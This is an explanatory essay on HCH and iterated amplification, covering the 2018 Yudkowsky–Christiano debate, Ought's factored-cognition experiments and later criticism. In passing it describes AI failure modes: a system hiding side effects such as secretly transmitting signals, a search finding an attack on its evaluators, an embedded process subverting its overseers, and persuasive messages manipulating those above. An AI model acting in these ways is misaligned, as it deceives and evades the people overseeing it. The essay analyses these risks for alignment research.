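# Whether hard thinking can be split into short tasks for people in HCH

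## What HCH is and why it depends on short tasks

HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", is an imaginary arrangement in which a person answers a question with the help of copies of themselves, each of whom can call on further copies. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described it in 2016 as a precise way to define what a person would conclude after far more thought than anyone has time for. It matters to AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to do what their operators intend, because Christiano also proposed training AI systems to approximate it. Nobody can build HCH itself, and even in theory the quality of its answers depends on whether people can split a hard problem into pieces small enough for someone to finish each one in minutes or hours, without holding the whole problem in mind.

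Paul Christiano's *Humans Consulting HCH* (2016, reposted in 2018) defines HCH by imagining a man, Hugh, who has a question-answering machine. The machine gives exactly the answer that Hugh would give if he had such a machine to consult. So the Hugh it imitates can also consult a machine, which imitates a Hugh who can consult a machine, and so on without end. This forms a tree in which Hugh, at the top, sends questions to copies of himself, they send narrower questions to copies below them, and each copy returns its answer to whoever asked.

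Richard Kennaway, a commenter on Christiano's post, pointed out that if Hugh responds to a question by asking the machine, every copy will do the same. Another commenter, Vaniver, replied that whether this ends depends on how Hugh behaves. If Hugh passes each question on unchanged, the chain of copies is infinite and nobody does any work, but if he answers what he can and splits the rest, the tree of questions is finite. In Vaniver's example, Hugh cannot prove a mathematical conjecture but sees that he could if he had three lemmas. The copy who receives the first lemma finds that it needs three smaller ones, and a copy below proves one of those outright. Copies on different branches never communicate, so the tree might prove the same lemma thousands of times. Christiano conceded that the definition of HCH does not determine a single answer unless the copies eventually stop asking further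 questions.

*Paul's research agenda FAQ* (Alex Zhu, 2018), a summary that Christiano endorsed as reasonable, describes strong HCH, which is the same tree except that the copies can also message each other directly and read and write a shared memory. This lets the group carry out any computation that a computer could. Zhu noted that Christiano had by then come to use "HCH" for the strong version, while most people meant the plain tree, which is still the usual sense.

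The extra machinery can be modest. *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, by Ought, a nonprofit that later tested the idea with people, suggests using pointers. A pointer is a label that stands for a piece of material, and a worker can open it or pass it along unopened. The group couldn't sort a list of a million items without pointers, because nobody could give the whole list to the first worker. Workers who can use pointers and ask subquestions could run any program, each carrying out one step.

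### How training approaches the tree

Amplification means making a more capable system by letting many copies of a weaker one work together on a question. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes a concrete version in which the weaker system is an AI model, X, and a human expert, H, coordinates the copies. H thinks of a subquestion that would help, and a copy of X answers it. After repeating this a fixed number of times, H writes the final answer. The collaboration can be inefficient, because the model can learn from it even if ten copies together do just 10% better than one copy alone. The copies can also work one after another, so work that is hard to do in parallel is not the obstacle it is for human teams.

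The other half is distillation, which trains a single fast model to do what the slow, amplified group does. In the 2018 experiments, X learned to predict the group's final answer from the question without going through subquestions. The improved X then became H's helper for the next round. According to OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), a plain-language companion to the paper, the human must be able to identify the smaller components of a given piece of a task and do the very smallest pieces unaided, such as deciding whether one line in a computer's log file looks suspicious.

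If both halves of this process worked perfectly, each round would bring it closer to the ideal, HCH. In the first round, X would learn to answer as H would alone. In the second, H would consult copies of that model, forming a tree two levels deep, and X would learn to answer like the tree. The third round would give three levels, and so on. Christiano and colleagues write that, if all goes well, the final model "approximates" an exponentially large team of copies of H. Actual training falls short of that. In their tests, X was always somewhat less accurate than the group it was learning from, and the group's accuracy slipped with depth, because a right answer at one level requires several right answers from the level below. The finished model may also learn shortcuts that treat a problem as a whole instead of splitting it. HCH is therefore a standard mainly for the model's answers rather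 than its inner workings. If the tree of people would get a question wrong, a model that imitated it perfectly would make the same mistake.

### Why each person gets so little time

The 2016 definition sets no time limit. The limit comes from training, where somebody has to show the model repeatedly how to split questions and combine answers. Christiano and colleagues tried the method on five toy problems, such as finding the shortest path between two points in a network, with a short program standing in for the human. Training called on that program between 6,000 and 24,000 times per problem, while learning the same problems from correct answers took tens of millions of examples. The researchers expected realistic tasks to need many more demonstrations, and they said explicitly that a program's ability to split toy problems doesn't show whether people can split interesting ones.

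When people replace the program, long tasks require far more labour. If each demonstration takes 15 minutes, 20,000 of them take 5,000 hours, or two and a half years of one person's work at 2,000 hours a year. At a working day each they take 80 years, and at a month each nearly 1,700. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018) gives this as the reason Christiano's imagined people worked for a day at most, since month-long runs would never produce enough labelled cases. Ought used 15-minute tasks. Neither length is special, but both are very short compared with the time a researcher spends on a problem.

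A short turn also limits a worker's context, meaning how much they can see and keep in mind while doing their part. For example, a worker might be asked for the largest risks in building a design described in a hundred-page document. Nobody can read the document in 15 minutes, let alone think about it. Christiano and colleagues hoped that a person could split the question without having read everything, looking at small parts as needed, until the smallest questions depended on isolated facts.

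### A worked tree

Their own example of a real task is a city choosing between two designs for its public transit system. The person at the top might ask which design is more useful, which costs less, and what could go wrong with each. The copy asked about usefulness asks, among other things, how many people are likely to ride. That leads to a question about how many ride now, then perhaps to one about how reliable the ticket-gate counts are, and at the sixth level to something like how many passengers one station recorded in March. As the answers come back up, the copies use the facts to make estimates and the estimates to compare the designs. Near the top, the work shifts to value judgments, since somebody must decide how much a shorter commute for one district is worth against a higher bill for everyone.

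Now suppose that everyone above the bottom level asks ten subquestions and that there are six levels, counting the top. The number of people is

1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 + 10,000 + 100,000 = 111,111.

At 15 minutes each they put in about 27,800 hours, or 14 working years.

Despite that total, the tree may not be able to do what one person could do in 14 years. Nine-tenths of the hours go to the 100,000 people on the bottom level, who look up or work out small things. The person at the top has 15 minutes to understand the question, write ten subquestions, read ten answers and reach a verdict. Even if they spent all of it on the subquestions, they would have only 90 seconds for each. And if people ask all their subquestions at once, the longest chain runs through six people, so no line of reasoning lasts longer than an hour and a half. This hardly matters for ridership counts, but it matters a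 good deal if the answer to the transit question depends on an idea about cities that takes a month to understand.

In a comment on *Humans Consulting HCH*, cousin_it asked Christiano about a bigger tree, with ten levels, ten queries per person and a day for each person. Christiano guessed that it could roughly get from "no calculus to general relativity", at least if the people have pointers, though he added that most people are less optimistic. Such a tree has about 1.1 billion people, who at 250 working days a year supply more than four million years of work. cousin_it was unconvinced, since a day isn't enough even to get fluent with calculus. The tree's size alone doesn't answer this objection, because each person starts the day knowing no calculus.

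### Handing notes from copy to copy

A better argument for the tree than its total hours is that it can contain a relay. In a relay, a person works on a problem for 15 minutes, writes down how far they got, and hands the notes to a fresh copy, who does the same. In the scheme that Ought calls iteration, each worker receives the original problem, the previous partial answer and the number of turns remaining. If nothing gets lost at the handovers, a long enough relay can do whatever one person could do by thinking for the same total time. To start a relay within the tree, Hugh need only ask a single subquestion, "carry on from these notes", and have his copy do likewise. The 111,111 people in the transit example could also remove the limit of an hour and a half by asking their subquestions one at a time and including the earlier answers in each new question.

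Zhu further argues that if the tree can imitate one person thinking for a long time, it can imitate a team of such people, then a team of teams, and eventually the mental work of an economy the size of the United States. The larger cases all depend on the tree being able to imitate that one person.

That step works only if the notes contain everything the next copy needs. Ought states part of this condition, that workers can write and read the notes in the time available. The condition applies even in a tree where nobody intends to run a relay. A worker who keeps thinking while waiting for an answer breaks the time limit, so Ought preferred to bring in a new worker each time an answer comes back. Anything the first worker had not written down is then lost. Ought judged this loss probably acceptable as long as workers could leave notes.

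Whether short turns connected by notes are acceptable surely depends on the problem. Results, sources and failed attempts are easy to write down. But a researcher a year into a problem also has a sense of which approaches are likely to fail, and a fluency with the concepts that comes from using them. It is much less clear that anyone can write these down in a form a stranger could absorb in five minutes. Reading the notes also takes time away from new work. If a person spends five minutes of a 15-minute turn reading and five writing, five minutes remain for new work. If the notes take ten minutes to read, no time remains, and adding more copies of the person does not help.

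In the comments on Yudkowsky's essay, one participant found it hard to believe that 100,000 scientists working for a week each, one after another, could fail to match a single scientist working for a year. They would have roughly 1,900 times as many hours, so they could waste nearly all of them and still get more done. Another participant could easily imagine each scientist needing the whole week to digest the earlier work before being replaced by someone who has to do the same, in which case the extra hours would not help. The proposed solution was to spread the knowledge over many people so that no one has to absorb all of it, though its defender agreed that whether this works is an open question. It should work when the next step draws on a small part of the earlier work, but it is harder when a new idea depends on seeing many parts together.

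Two questions follow, and an arrangement could pass on one while failing on the other. Can splitting a problem into short tasks produce the answer when the problem requires learning a new field or having a new insight? Yudkowsky doubted this in 2018. If it can, do the people doing the tasks understand enough of the whole to check it, or are they like someone who carries out one step of a program without knowing what the program is for?

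## The 2018 argument between Yudkowsky and Christiano

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote his objections to Christiano's approach in March 2018. MIRI published them on 19 May, with Christiano's replies inserted. Christiano agreed that the difficulties were real but was more hopeful about overcoming them. He attributed part of the disagreement to different views about which kinds of thinking people can split up. The argument continued for months in online comments, where other people raised some of the sharper objections.

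### An invention that nobody in the group understands

Christiano had challenged Yudkowsky to name something Christiano's system could not do. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, Yudkowsky answered by describing a group of identical people who live for one day each. They are bright, but they start out knowing only arithmetic and reach algebra by evening. The group has to invent Hessian-free optimization, a technique for training neural networks. Training adjusts a network's numbers to reduce its errors, and the adjustments can be larger and better aimed if the method uses both the slope of the error and how that slope changes. The full table of those changes, called the Hessian, is too big to write down for a large network. The technique instead calculates the table's effect on one direction at a time, without building the table.

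Yudkowsky admitted that his example, Hessian-free optimization, was already dated, but he wanted an idea with no everyday equivalent. People can picture a second derivative as acceleration. He knew of no metaphor that would let someone without calculus use Hessian-free optimization in an engineering design. If one existed, people without calculus would be unlikely to think of it.

If the group works only with ideas that its members understand, it never finds the technique, because nobody lives long enough to learn the mathematics. It might find the technique if the members passed symbols around according to simple rules, so that together they ran a program intelligent enough to invent it. But then the members are human transistors, parts of a computation that none of them understands. Yudkowsky compared them to an immortal dog that has learned to operate a computer.

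In that case, their good intentions don't affect the result. Each person may refuse to write a symbol, but nobody can tell from the symbols whether the group is using the technique for good or evil. Yudkowsky compared this to the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, in which a man who speaks only English produces Chinese replies by following written instructions. The room can order a meal in Chinese, but the man inside can't make it order the food he likes.

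In the second half of the dilemma, Yudkowsky conceded that the group could produce the answer, but denied that it could do so while its members understood enough to steer it. One commenter suggested companies as a counterexample, since they do things that no employee could do alone, and their executives still have a fair idea of the whole. Companies do show that partial understanding is possible, but their executives spend years learning the business, while the people in Yudkowsky's argument have only a day.

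Christiano replied that he wasn't assuming a group of well-meaning parts would itself be well-meaning. He thought systems go wrong because of specific optimization pressures, meaning processes that favour whatever scores well on some measure. For example, training the group to get high approval ratings from its own short-lived members would favour anything that raised the ratings, including tricks. He planned to start with weak systems free of harmful pressures, combine them in ways that added ability but no new pressures, and repeat.

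This reply shows that ignorance isn't dangerous in itself. Clerks can safely do one step each of a long division without understanding division, but somebody chose long division knowing what it does. If the group runs a program that can invent Hessian-free optimization, somebody has to know that the program contains no harmful search, and the members can't learn this from their own steps. Christiano granted that well-meaning people could carry out such a search, and that this would put him "back to square one".

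Splitting a task can also go wrong without any clever program. *Paul's research agenda FAQ* gives an example in which one group decides to raise YouTube's revenue by increasing views. A second group, which doesn't know what the views are for, raises the number by counting each view three times. Christiano wanted people to be able to split every task that matters safely, without building an intelligent machine out of human transistors, but he did not yet have a method. Zhu listed whether this can be done among the main open problems.

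Christiano proposed to settle the disagreement by finding simple tasks on which he and Yudkowsky expected different results, and trying them. He ruled out the Hessian-free case as a test because developing new algorithms was far beyond the machine learning of the time. In 2020, he admitted that progress had been slower than he hoped, but still held that designing Hessian-free optimization was not among the harder cases.

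The other half of the dilemma is whether people with little time each would reach the idea at all. Christiano had offered AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, as a model of amplification. Yudkowsky pointed out that AlphaGo could use the rules of Go to determine who had won. He imagined a network that improves its move a little when it runs for longer, but only up to a point. He argued that training a second network to imitate the results and running that for longer wouldn't produce a champion, because nothing outside the networks shows which moves are better. Amplification can likewise take people only as far as they would get by thinking indefinitely. Christiano agreed, and said he expected even people with little time each to converge on good enough answers eventually.

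Zhu put numbers on this kind of optimism. Suppose that a person with an IQ of 180 who knows only arithmetic could prove Fermat's last theorem in 2,000 years. Suppose also that someone with an IQ of 160 needs 100 years to make the progress that this person makes in one, and that the same ratio holds from 160 to 140 and from 140 to 120. Then a person with an IQ of 120 could prove the theorem in

2,000 × 100 × 100 × 100 = 2,000,000,000 years.

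The ratios are guesses, but the bigger problem is that all these people remember what they have learned. Unless written notes can replace memory, the calculation doesn't apply to people who start each morning knowing only arithmetic.

### Skills that people cannot put into words

In a mid-2018 comment on Zhu's FAQ, Yudkowsky argued that the reasoning people can say aloud or write down is not enough for general intelligence, at least in any reasonable amount of time, because much of what makes people intelligent happens below the level of words. His example was a person of average intelligence who can reason aloud about Go but cannot learn from playing it. Such a person lacks something essential, and so would a group that did all its thinking in writing. To make up for this, the group would have to include "learn an intuition for Go by playing Go" as one of its steps, and it is hard to see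 how anyone could inspect that step and judge whether it was safe.

According to the FAQ, HCH can play Go by searching through the possible moves. It can, but a Go position often has around 250 legal moves, so looking ten moves ahead means considering about 10²⁴ sequences, which Yudkowsky's condition about reasonable time rules out. Zhu noted that in practice amplification and distillation would train a network much as AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, was trained, with the network learning quick judgments from much smaller searches. This works well for Go, where every game ends in a result, but a researcher's sense of which idea is worth a year's work gets feedback far more slowly, if at all.

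Christiano had addressed a similar case in May. When Yudkowsky used calculus as an example of knowledge that short-lived people could not share, Christiano answered that people can distribute anything they can formalize, and that intuition only helps them reach conclusions they could reach more slowly by following formal rules. This seems right for checking a proof, where each line follows from earlier ones. But his answer assumes that the group can take the slower route, and Christiano noticed another problem. If people only manipulate formulas, they may not be able to tell whether a theory is merely making predictions or doing something harmful, which is the same problem as with human transistors.

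Yudkowsky argued that anyone who could inspect small steps of thought and know that they added up to a safe and intelligent whole would already know enough to build a safe AI directly. Christiano agreed that any safe way of amplifying people could probably also yield a safe AI without amplification, though one that needed a great deal of computation, and said this was a great reason to expect the problem to be hard. He guessed that this issue accounted for half of their disagreement, and that the other half was about whether the usual training methods could ever guarantee against rare but disastrous failures.

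Wei Dai, another participant in these discussions, made what Christiano called a "tight impossibility argument". A translator learns by practising on whole sentences, and the skill is stored in the connections of the translator's brain. It can be used only by giving that brain the kind of input it practised on, so if each copy of the translator sees only a word or two, the group cannot use the skill even though every copy has it. In *Capability amplification*, Christiano calls a limit of this kind an obstruction, meaning some measure of ability that the procedure cannot always increase. He acknowledged that in science, using a person's training may require that person to hold an entire hypothesis in mind.

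Showing a translator only one word at a time is a safety measure, because a long message has more room to manipulate or confuse its reader. One version of the proposal gives each person fewer than 100 bits of input, about a dozen letters. In *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (2018), Wei Dai applied the problem of short inputs to corrigibility, which roughly means being helpful to the user and keeping the user in control. If people pass on their understanding of corrigibility in large chunks, the material may corrupt them, but small chunks would lose much of that understanding. So the judgment that is supposed to keep the system safe may itself be a skill that can't be split into short tasks. The post and the discussion around it won $5,000 in *Prize for probable problems*, a contest for problems with Christiano's approach.

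Christiano accepted the argument and changed what he asked of the group. The group doesn't have to extract the translator's skill, because it can learn to translate from scratch, using the same sort of data the translator learned from. The question is then whether enough copies of a person who had never practised the task could work out how to learn it. This answers the claim that a skill held in one brain is lost for good, but it assumes that the data exist. They do for translation, but may not for a scientist whose judgment comes from decades of unrecorded failures. What the group learns may also be opaque. Zhu reported Christiano's view that people would at some point have to rely on regularities of the form "X commonly leads to Y" without breaking them down further.

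### A week each or ten minutes each

Most of these objections weaken as people get more time, so it matters how much time each person needs. Christiano discussed this in the comments on *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* with someone who was almost certainly Zhu, whose FAQ uses the same images of human transistors and ants. Their example was working out how to copy a human mind into a computer and run it 10,000 times faster. Zhu thought that however people split this problem, it would take the equivalent of at least a year's reasoning by a competent scientist, with new conclusions building on earlier ones.

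Christiano answered with the relay of 100,000 scientists who have a week each. Zhu conceded it was plausible that large teams with a week each could safely reproduce any human intellectual progress. But he was more sceptical about a trillion scientists with ten minutes each, even though they would have about 40,000 times as many hours in total, counting a week as 40 hours. He thought ten million ten-minute scientists could not match one scientist with a week unless they became human transistors.

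Zhu's reason was the time needed to catch up. He guessed that a scientist could absorb a good summary of everything the group had found in a day or two, which leaves most of the week for building on it. Someone with ten minutes never finishes catching up, so each person knows only a fragment of what the group has found. Zhu had not thought hard about the exact threshold and said he might revise it.

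A day or two seems optimistic to me for science in general, though it may be enough for people who already have the right training. Learning a modern science from the beginning takes years, and catching up takes longer as the group discovers more. So Zhu's concession about trained scientists doesn't help much with Yudkowsky's people, who start from arithmetic.

Christiano answered that the group must split the knowledge as well as the work. Its members might pass around an object such as "the theory that satisfies both A and B", with one person responsible for A and another for B. For the mind-copying problem, different people could consider different approaches, check separate constraints and compare a hypothesis with separate observations. Zhu agreed with all of this. Christiano asked him to name an operation that a person can perform on knowledge in their head but a group cannot perform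 on knowledge spread among its members. Christiano could imagine exceptions himself, for problems that need unusual creativity or complex concepts that people handle intuitively.

Much research does split in the way Christiano described. But asking for a theory that satisfies A and B is much easier than finding one. Finding it may require seeing how A restricts the ways of meeting B, which takes either one person who has both in mind or a great many messages. Zhu's FAQ includes the question of how copies of a person who knows no calculus could build a rocket. Zhu answered that the plain tree would struggle, and that copies with a shared memory might manage by working like ants in a colony, though he wrote that the details still confused him. The group would then know how to build a rocket although no single copy did, which is very close to what Yudkowsky feared.

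### Work too large to hand over

Another commenter asked what each person would hand to the next. Some procedures require handing over very little. The simplex algorithm, a standard method for finding the best plan within a set of limits, keeps everything it needs in one table, so a person can update the table once and pass it on. Other searches depend on all the places already tried and on accumulated judgments about where to look next. The commenter suspected that the most interesting scientific and engineering problems require this second kind of search.

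If the branches of a game tree are unrelated, each person needs to talk only to the person above and the people below. But a good player who studies one line of play often learns something that applies to the others. The commenter imagined a better AlphaGo that refined its intuition during a game, and argued that this would require links between branches, which the tree doesn't have.

Christiano replied that a branch can get the effect of such a link by rerunning another whole branch as one of its own subquestions. If every branch needs the results of all earlier ones and recomputes them, each new branch takes twice as many runs as the one before, and 20 branches take 1,048,575 runs instead of 20. Christiano didn't mind this waste, because HCH is only an ideal and never has to compete with real systems on speed. In training, only a few people work at any moment, and the model stands in for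 the rest of the tree.

So the missing links don't limit what the tree can compute, though they may limit what a person in it can use. Suppose a branch has developed a feel for the position and reports its conclusion in three sentences. Whoever reruns the branch gets the same three sentences without the feel, unless the group has found a way to spread that feel over many people. The commenter also doubted that splitting up a search would help with safety. If people only carry out their part of a search faithfully, their values hardly matter, and safety depends on whether the search was a good one to run.

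### Replacing insight with search

Some solutions seem to come from a flash of insight, and people usually can't describe the mental search that produced it. Christiano suggested that the group could do without the insight by trying huge numbers of proposals and checking each one. People who could never derive Hessian-free optimization might still notice that one of a vast number of proposed training programs worked better than the rest. When the commenter worried about covering all the possibilities, Christiano answered that the group could pick proposals at random. He accepted that this only replaces the problem of finding a good solution with that of securely recognizing one.

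Checkers must be very accurate to recognize a rare solution. Suppose one proposal in a billion is right and the checkers wrongly accept one bad proposal in a million. Out of a billion proposals, they will accept about 1,000 bad ones along with the good one. Their error rate has to fall below one in a billion before an accepted proposal is more likely right than wrong. A search this wide will also tend to find whatever the checkers are worst at judging. Christiano himself raised the possibility that the search turns up an attack on the process that evaluates solutions. He answered that the checking can be a much larger operation than the search, provided that people can split the checking too.

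Yudkowsky also objected that an AI able to imitate people exactly would already be dangerously powerful. He argued that a less exact imitation could have hidden side effects, like a program that solves a Rubik's cube but also secretly transmits phone signals.

Christiano considered a similar danger in theories that the group adopts only because they predict well. Such a theory might contain a process with its own aims. But the process would have to think about how to subvert the group, and people can catch it if they can split the task of understanding those thoughts. He argued that this is easier than the original problem, because the checkers need only the kinds of search that the process itself uses. This keeps the argument from being circular, but it still requires that people can understand such thoughts piece by piece. Yudkowsky meant his Go example to show that some of the most important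 thoughts can't be understood that way.

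## Tests with people who saw only part of the problem, 2018–2020

Commenting on *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* in 2018, Christiano wrote that people with moderate training had a good chance of learning to break a task like inventing Hessian-free optimization into tiny pieces without acting as human transistors. If they could, he expected good demonstrations within one to two years. For hard tasks, the demonstrations would be partial. A group might work out some parts of the reasoning in detail, let ordinary people answer the rest directly, and then work out any of those answers that someone challenged.

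Ought did most of the testing. In July 2018, it described its project, called factored cognition, as finding out whether people can answer difficult questions by each handling a small piece without knowing the big picture (Ought, 2018).

### Splitting the making of answers

The first sessions mostly used reading questions from the SAT, an American university entrance test. Ought (2018) reported in December that seven to ten people from OpenAI, MIRI and similar organisations had met online for seven one-hour sessions. Software called Mosaic showed each person one question from the tree, usually for 90 seconds. In that time they could answer it or write subquestions for someone else.

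A reading question that takes one person five to ten minutes took the group at least one to two hours, or about 12 times as long. Each session lasted an hour, so the participants finished only a few of the questions they attempted. Ought was confident that the participants could learn to answer such questions reliably with more practice and time, and judged factored cognition "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard". But it suspected that the sessions had not yet tested the hardest part of the problem. That seems right, because an SAT passage contains nearly everything a reader needs, and nobody has to learn a new field to understand it.

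Some of the trouble came from the 90-second limit, which made people frantic, so Ought came to prefer limiting how much text each person could read and write, for example to 400 characters. It also introduced oracles, people with the full background and unlimited time. They answered the subquestions that the group could obviously have split further, and everyone else worked on those where this was in doubt. This saves a lot of work, but it puts someone who has seen the whole text back into the tree, so a success depends on the oracles being right about which parts were easy.

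### Splitting the checking

In March 2019, Ought switched from asking groups to produce answers to asking them to judge answers produced by experts, an approach it called factored evaluation. *What we do and why* (2019), which Ought published that October, gives four reasons for the change. First, any interesting task had needed an extremely large tree. Second, rebuilding an answer from small pieces is wasted effort if an expert can already supply it. Third, checking an answer is often easier than finding one, as with a Sudoku. Fourth, a judgment that one answer is better than another gives an AI model something to aim for in training, rather than just an example to copy.

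The change set aside whether people who each had little time would reach a new idea at all. It was still relevant to Christiano's suggestion that a group could replace insight with a wide search, because such a search works only if people can split the job of recognizing a good result.

In the new experiments, a judge had to decide what a reviewer thought of an album, but could read at most 650 characters of the review. Two experts who had read the whole review offered different answers. One was honest and the other was trying to trick the judge. The judge could ask them up to six questions, and each question started a new round in which a different judge decided which expert's reply to believe. The experts could argue as they liked, but they could not lie about what the review said or where a quotation came from in it.

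More than 60 people together spent over 150 hours a week on these experiments, but by October Ought had not shown that the method worked reliably. In an extreme case, 22 people worked through 195 assignments on a tree with 42 subquestions and had no verdict on the top question after two months. Ought then let the two experts agree on a single path down the tree and concede the rest.

Ought had also hoped that good strategies would emerge as people played, but many of the strategies that players tried suited only album reviews and the game's rules. Christiano and William Saunders, a researcher at Ought, proposed that judges always ask the experts for a procedure for choosing between the answers, and then follow it. Ought thought this and several other ideas were promising, but that none of them was sufficient. It concluded that a few people, preferably with some background in probability and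 logic, would have to work intensively on strategies.

### Film reviews, one step at a time

The most careful of these experiments was *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, which Ought published in January 2020. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it, either one they were at least 90% sure was true or one they were at least 90% sure was false. The expert then built a tree of evidence for the claim. In a two-level tree, several smaller claims supported the main one, and short quotations from the review supported each smaller claim. A second expert added quotations meant to undermine each step.

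Each judge saw one step without the rest of the tree or the review. Some judges estimated how likely the main claim was if all the smaller claims were true, and others estimated how likely a smaller claim was given its quotations. At least four people judged each step. Ought accepted a claim only if every step in its tree passed.

The analysis covered 2,722 judgments and 49 trees, 24 with true claims and 25 with false ones. Judges who saw a claim without evidence did no better than chance, which shows that they could not guess from the wording. When judges saw evidence, the results depended heavily on how Ought combined their estimates. In the table, precision is the share of accepted claims that were true, recall is the share of true claims that were accepted, and accuracy is the share of all claims classified correctly.

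| Evidence shown and settings used | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No evidence, best settings | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| One-level tree, best settings | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| Two-level tree, best settings | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| Two-level tree, another setting | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.59 |

After seeing the data, Ought chose the settings that gave the highest recall while keeping precision above 0.80. For two-level trees, it took almost the lowest of the judges' estimates for each step and passed the step if that estimate was above 23%. With this rule, the method accepted ten true claims and one false one, but rejected the other 14 true claims. The alternative setting, which sounds just as reasonable, took an estimate a quarter of the way up from the lowest and required it to exceed 50%. About four in ten of the claims accepted with that setting were false.

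The top row gives some idea of how much the choice of settings can inflate a result. Judges with no evidence were guessing, yet tuning the settings still raised their accuracy to 0.55. An accuracy of 0.59 is hardly better, though 0.69 probably reflects some real ability to spot bad arguments. The extra level may have contributed nothing. Ought could not show that two-level trees did better than one-level trees, even though some judges of two-level trees had more text to read.

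One of the false claims was, in simplified form, that a film features a group of high-school activists. In the supporting quotations, the reviewer called the activists "rich kids angry at their parents" and the film "a movie about slumming brats". A judge who sees only these words will reasonably think of teenagers. But the reviewer was mocking immature adults in their twenties. A reader of the whole review can tell this from various remarks, such as one that mentions an activist has graduated from college. The second expert could quote only 200 characters to correct the impression, and the remarks were scattered through a review that could be as long as 5,000 characters.

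The rules caused part of this failure. Most judges would presumably have understood if the second expert could have written "the reviewer uses 'kids' as an insult", and Ought planned to allow such rebuttals. The rules also prevented experts from pointing out missing evidence, because they could not quote what a review did not contain. In eight of the nine wrongly accepted trees that Ought examined, judges had failed to notice that evidence was missing.

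The rules are harder to blame for some of the true claims that the method rejected. A critic may spend two paragraphs describing scenes that make a film avant-garde without using the word, or make it clear that a film is good without any one sentence doing so. Ought expected larger trees to help, and they might, but somebody would still have to turn the effect of the whole passage into separate claims, and in this experiment that person had read all of it.

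Experts who had read the whole review did all the splitting. They were Ought employees who knew what the experiment was for and had instructions to choose claims that suited two-level trees. The experiment therefore tested whether people can check an argument in pieces after someone who understands it has divided it up, not whether they could have discovered anything that way. Evans's *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (2020) announced the results. Wei Dai later commented on it, asking whether this was Ought's final update on the subject. He found the results not very conclusive and could not find the further experiments Ought had talked about.

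### Ten minutes each, one after another

Ought had also tried a relay with real people, which Ben Goldhaber ran from September to November 2018. He and Owain Evans published a full account in July 2020. The problems came from Project Euler, a website of puzzles that require mathematics and programming. A simple puzzle asks how many ways there are to write 100 as a sum of smaller whole numbers. Each player had ten minutes with a code editor and a shared document for notes, and the website could confirm whether an answer was right.

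In total, 103 programmers volunteered. They started 40 problems, spent about 48 hours on them, and solved four. The low success rate may partly reflect how little time each problem received. Ought had counted 281 turns by the end of 2018, an average of about seven turns, or 70 minutes, per problem. Goldhaber and Evans estimated that one of their players working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes for a problem, so many of the relays stopped before even a solo player could have been expected to finish.

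The players' experiences are more informative than the score. One reported opening a ten-page document that recorded everything earlier players had tried, with no clear next step. In a few cases this player needed the full ten minutes to read the problem and the notes. The longest relay passed through 41 people and failed at least partly because of a single wrong line of code. No one had time to find it, since finding a bug often requires understanding both the problem and the program. Zhu had predicted this loss at handovers for scientists with ten minutes each, although here the earlier work amounted to a few hours rather than a whole science.

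The same player made the most progress when someone had left a self-contained job. For example, one problem needed a fast way to test whether a number is prime, which a programmer can write in ten minutes without knowing what it is for. On a problem called Prize Strings, three players in a row built on one another's work and reached the right answer. Players also began to label their notes so that others could tell which parts to skip, and some spent their turns tidying up. In at least one document, they concluded that certain people should only organize the notes.

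Goldhaber and Evans concluded that a relay of inexperienced players is probably less efficient than one person on problems like these. They said "probably" because they had not compared the two rigorously, and they thought players might improve with practice. Goldhaber later added that the experiment had not been very informative about factored cognition, since the problems, the teams or the software could have been at fault. Some players might not have been able to solve the problems alone, even with unlimited time.

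### The forecast two years later

In 2020, two years after Christiano's comment, a reader asked whether the demonstrations had appeared. Christiano answered, "I think not." He pointed to work on some physics problems, which he considered easier than inventing Hessian-free optimization but difficult for basically the same reasons. He was happy with the progress, though it was "much slower than I had hoped", and said that enough progress would satisfy the spirit of his forecast. He invited the reader to check again in a year and to count a lack of improvement as further evidence against him.

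Christiano said the delay mainly changed his views about people, institutions and getting things done. That is a reasonable reading of Ought's record, since much of its effort went into software, scheduling and finding participants. But he had predicted demonstrations as well as effort, and by his own account there were none.

### Wentworth's objection and the replies

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argued in August 2022 that the failure was predictable from ordinary working life. He called his post a rant and warned that his considered opinions were less harsh. In his view, HCH is an infinite bureaucracy, and real bureaucracies perform badly even though most of the people in them are trying to help, because coordination itself is hard. He gave the example of a business owner and a lawyer drafting a contract. The owner knows what the business needs, the lawyer knows the law, and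 both have every incentive to combine their knowledge. Wentworth would still expect an owner who also knew contract law to end up with a much better contract.

He took the relay as confirmation. A participant had told him that players kept repeating earlier work until one person, usually the same one, ignored the notes and solved the whole problem in a single turn. Goldhaber and Evans did not report this pattern, and their account of Prize Strings is quite different.

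One commenter objected that companies achieve things that individuals can't, often by dividing up the work. Wentworth replied that a hundred people can always match one person by letting one of them do the job. HCH requires a group to succeed when no member does a large part of the job. This must hold for every subproblem too, and a single one that people can't split could ruin the result. An engineer supported him from experience, writing that ten people can design a better product than any one of them, but only by constantly explaining things to one another until they all understand much of the whole. The best solution to a problem with a laser may be a different algorithm, and a person who knows only about the laser won't think of it. The engineer's account seems to me better evidence than the relay, because it concerns trained people with plenty of time.

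Wei Dai pointed out that economists trace most of the waste in organisations to employees having different interests. Copies of one person would have no reason to compete for credit. Wentworth answered that he had seen plenty of coordination problems in startups of about 20 people who basically shared a goal. Another commenter described a household whose members trusted each other to be honest but still spent hours each week during the pandemic negotiating what each of them could do. They saved most of that time by letting everyone do as they liked and pay the house a dollar for each one-in-a-million chance of infection. So people with shared aims still have to find out what matters to each other, but Wei Dai noted that a tree with unlimited free labour might be able to spare the effort.

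Wentworth also described a danger that good intentions would not prevent. Suppose a copy far down the tree ignores its question and sends back an argument that the person at the top urgently needs to hear something. If the argument is persuasive, the copies above will pass it on, whether or not it is correct. A huge tree would produce many such messages, and the ones people found hardest to resist would reach the top.

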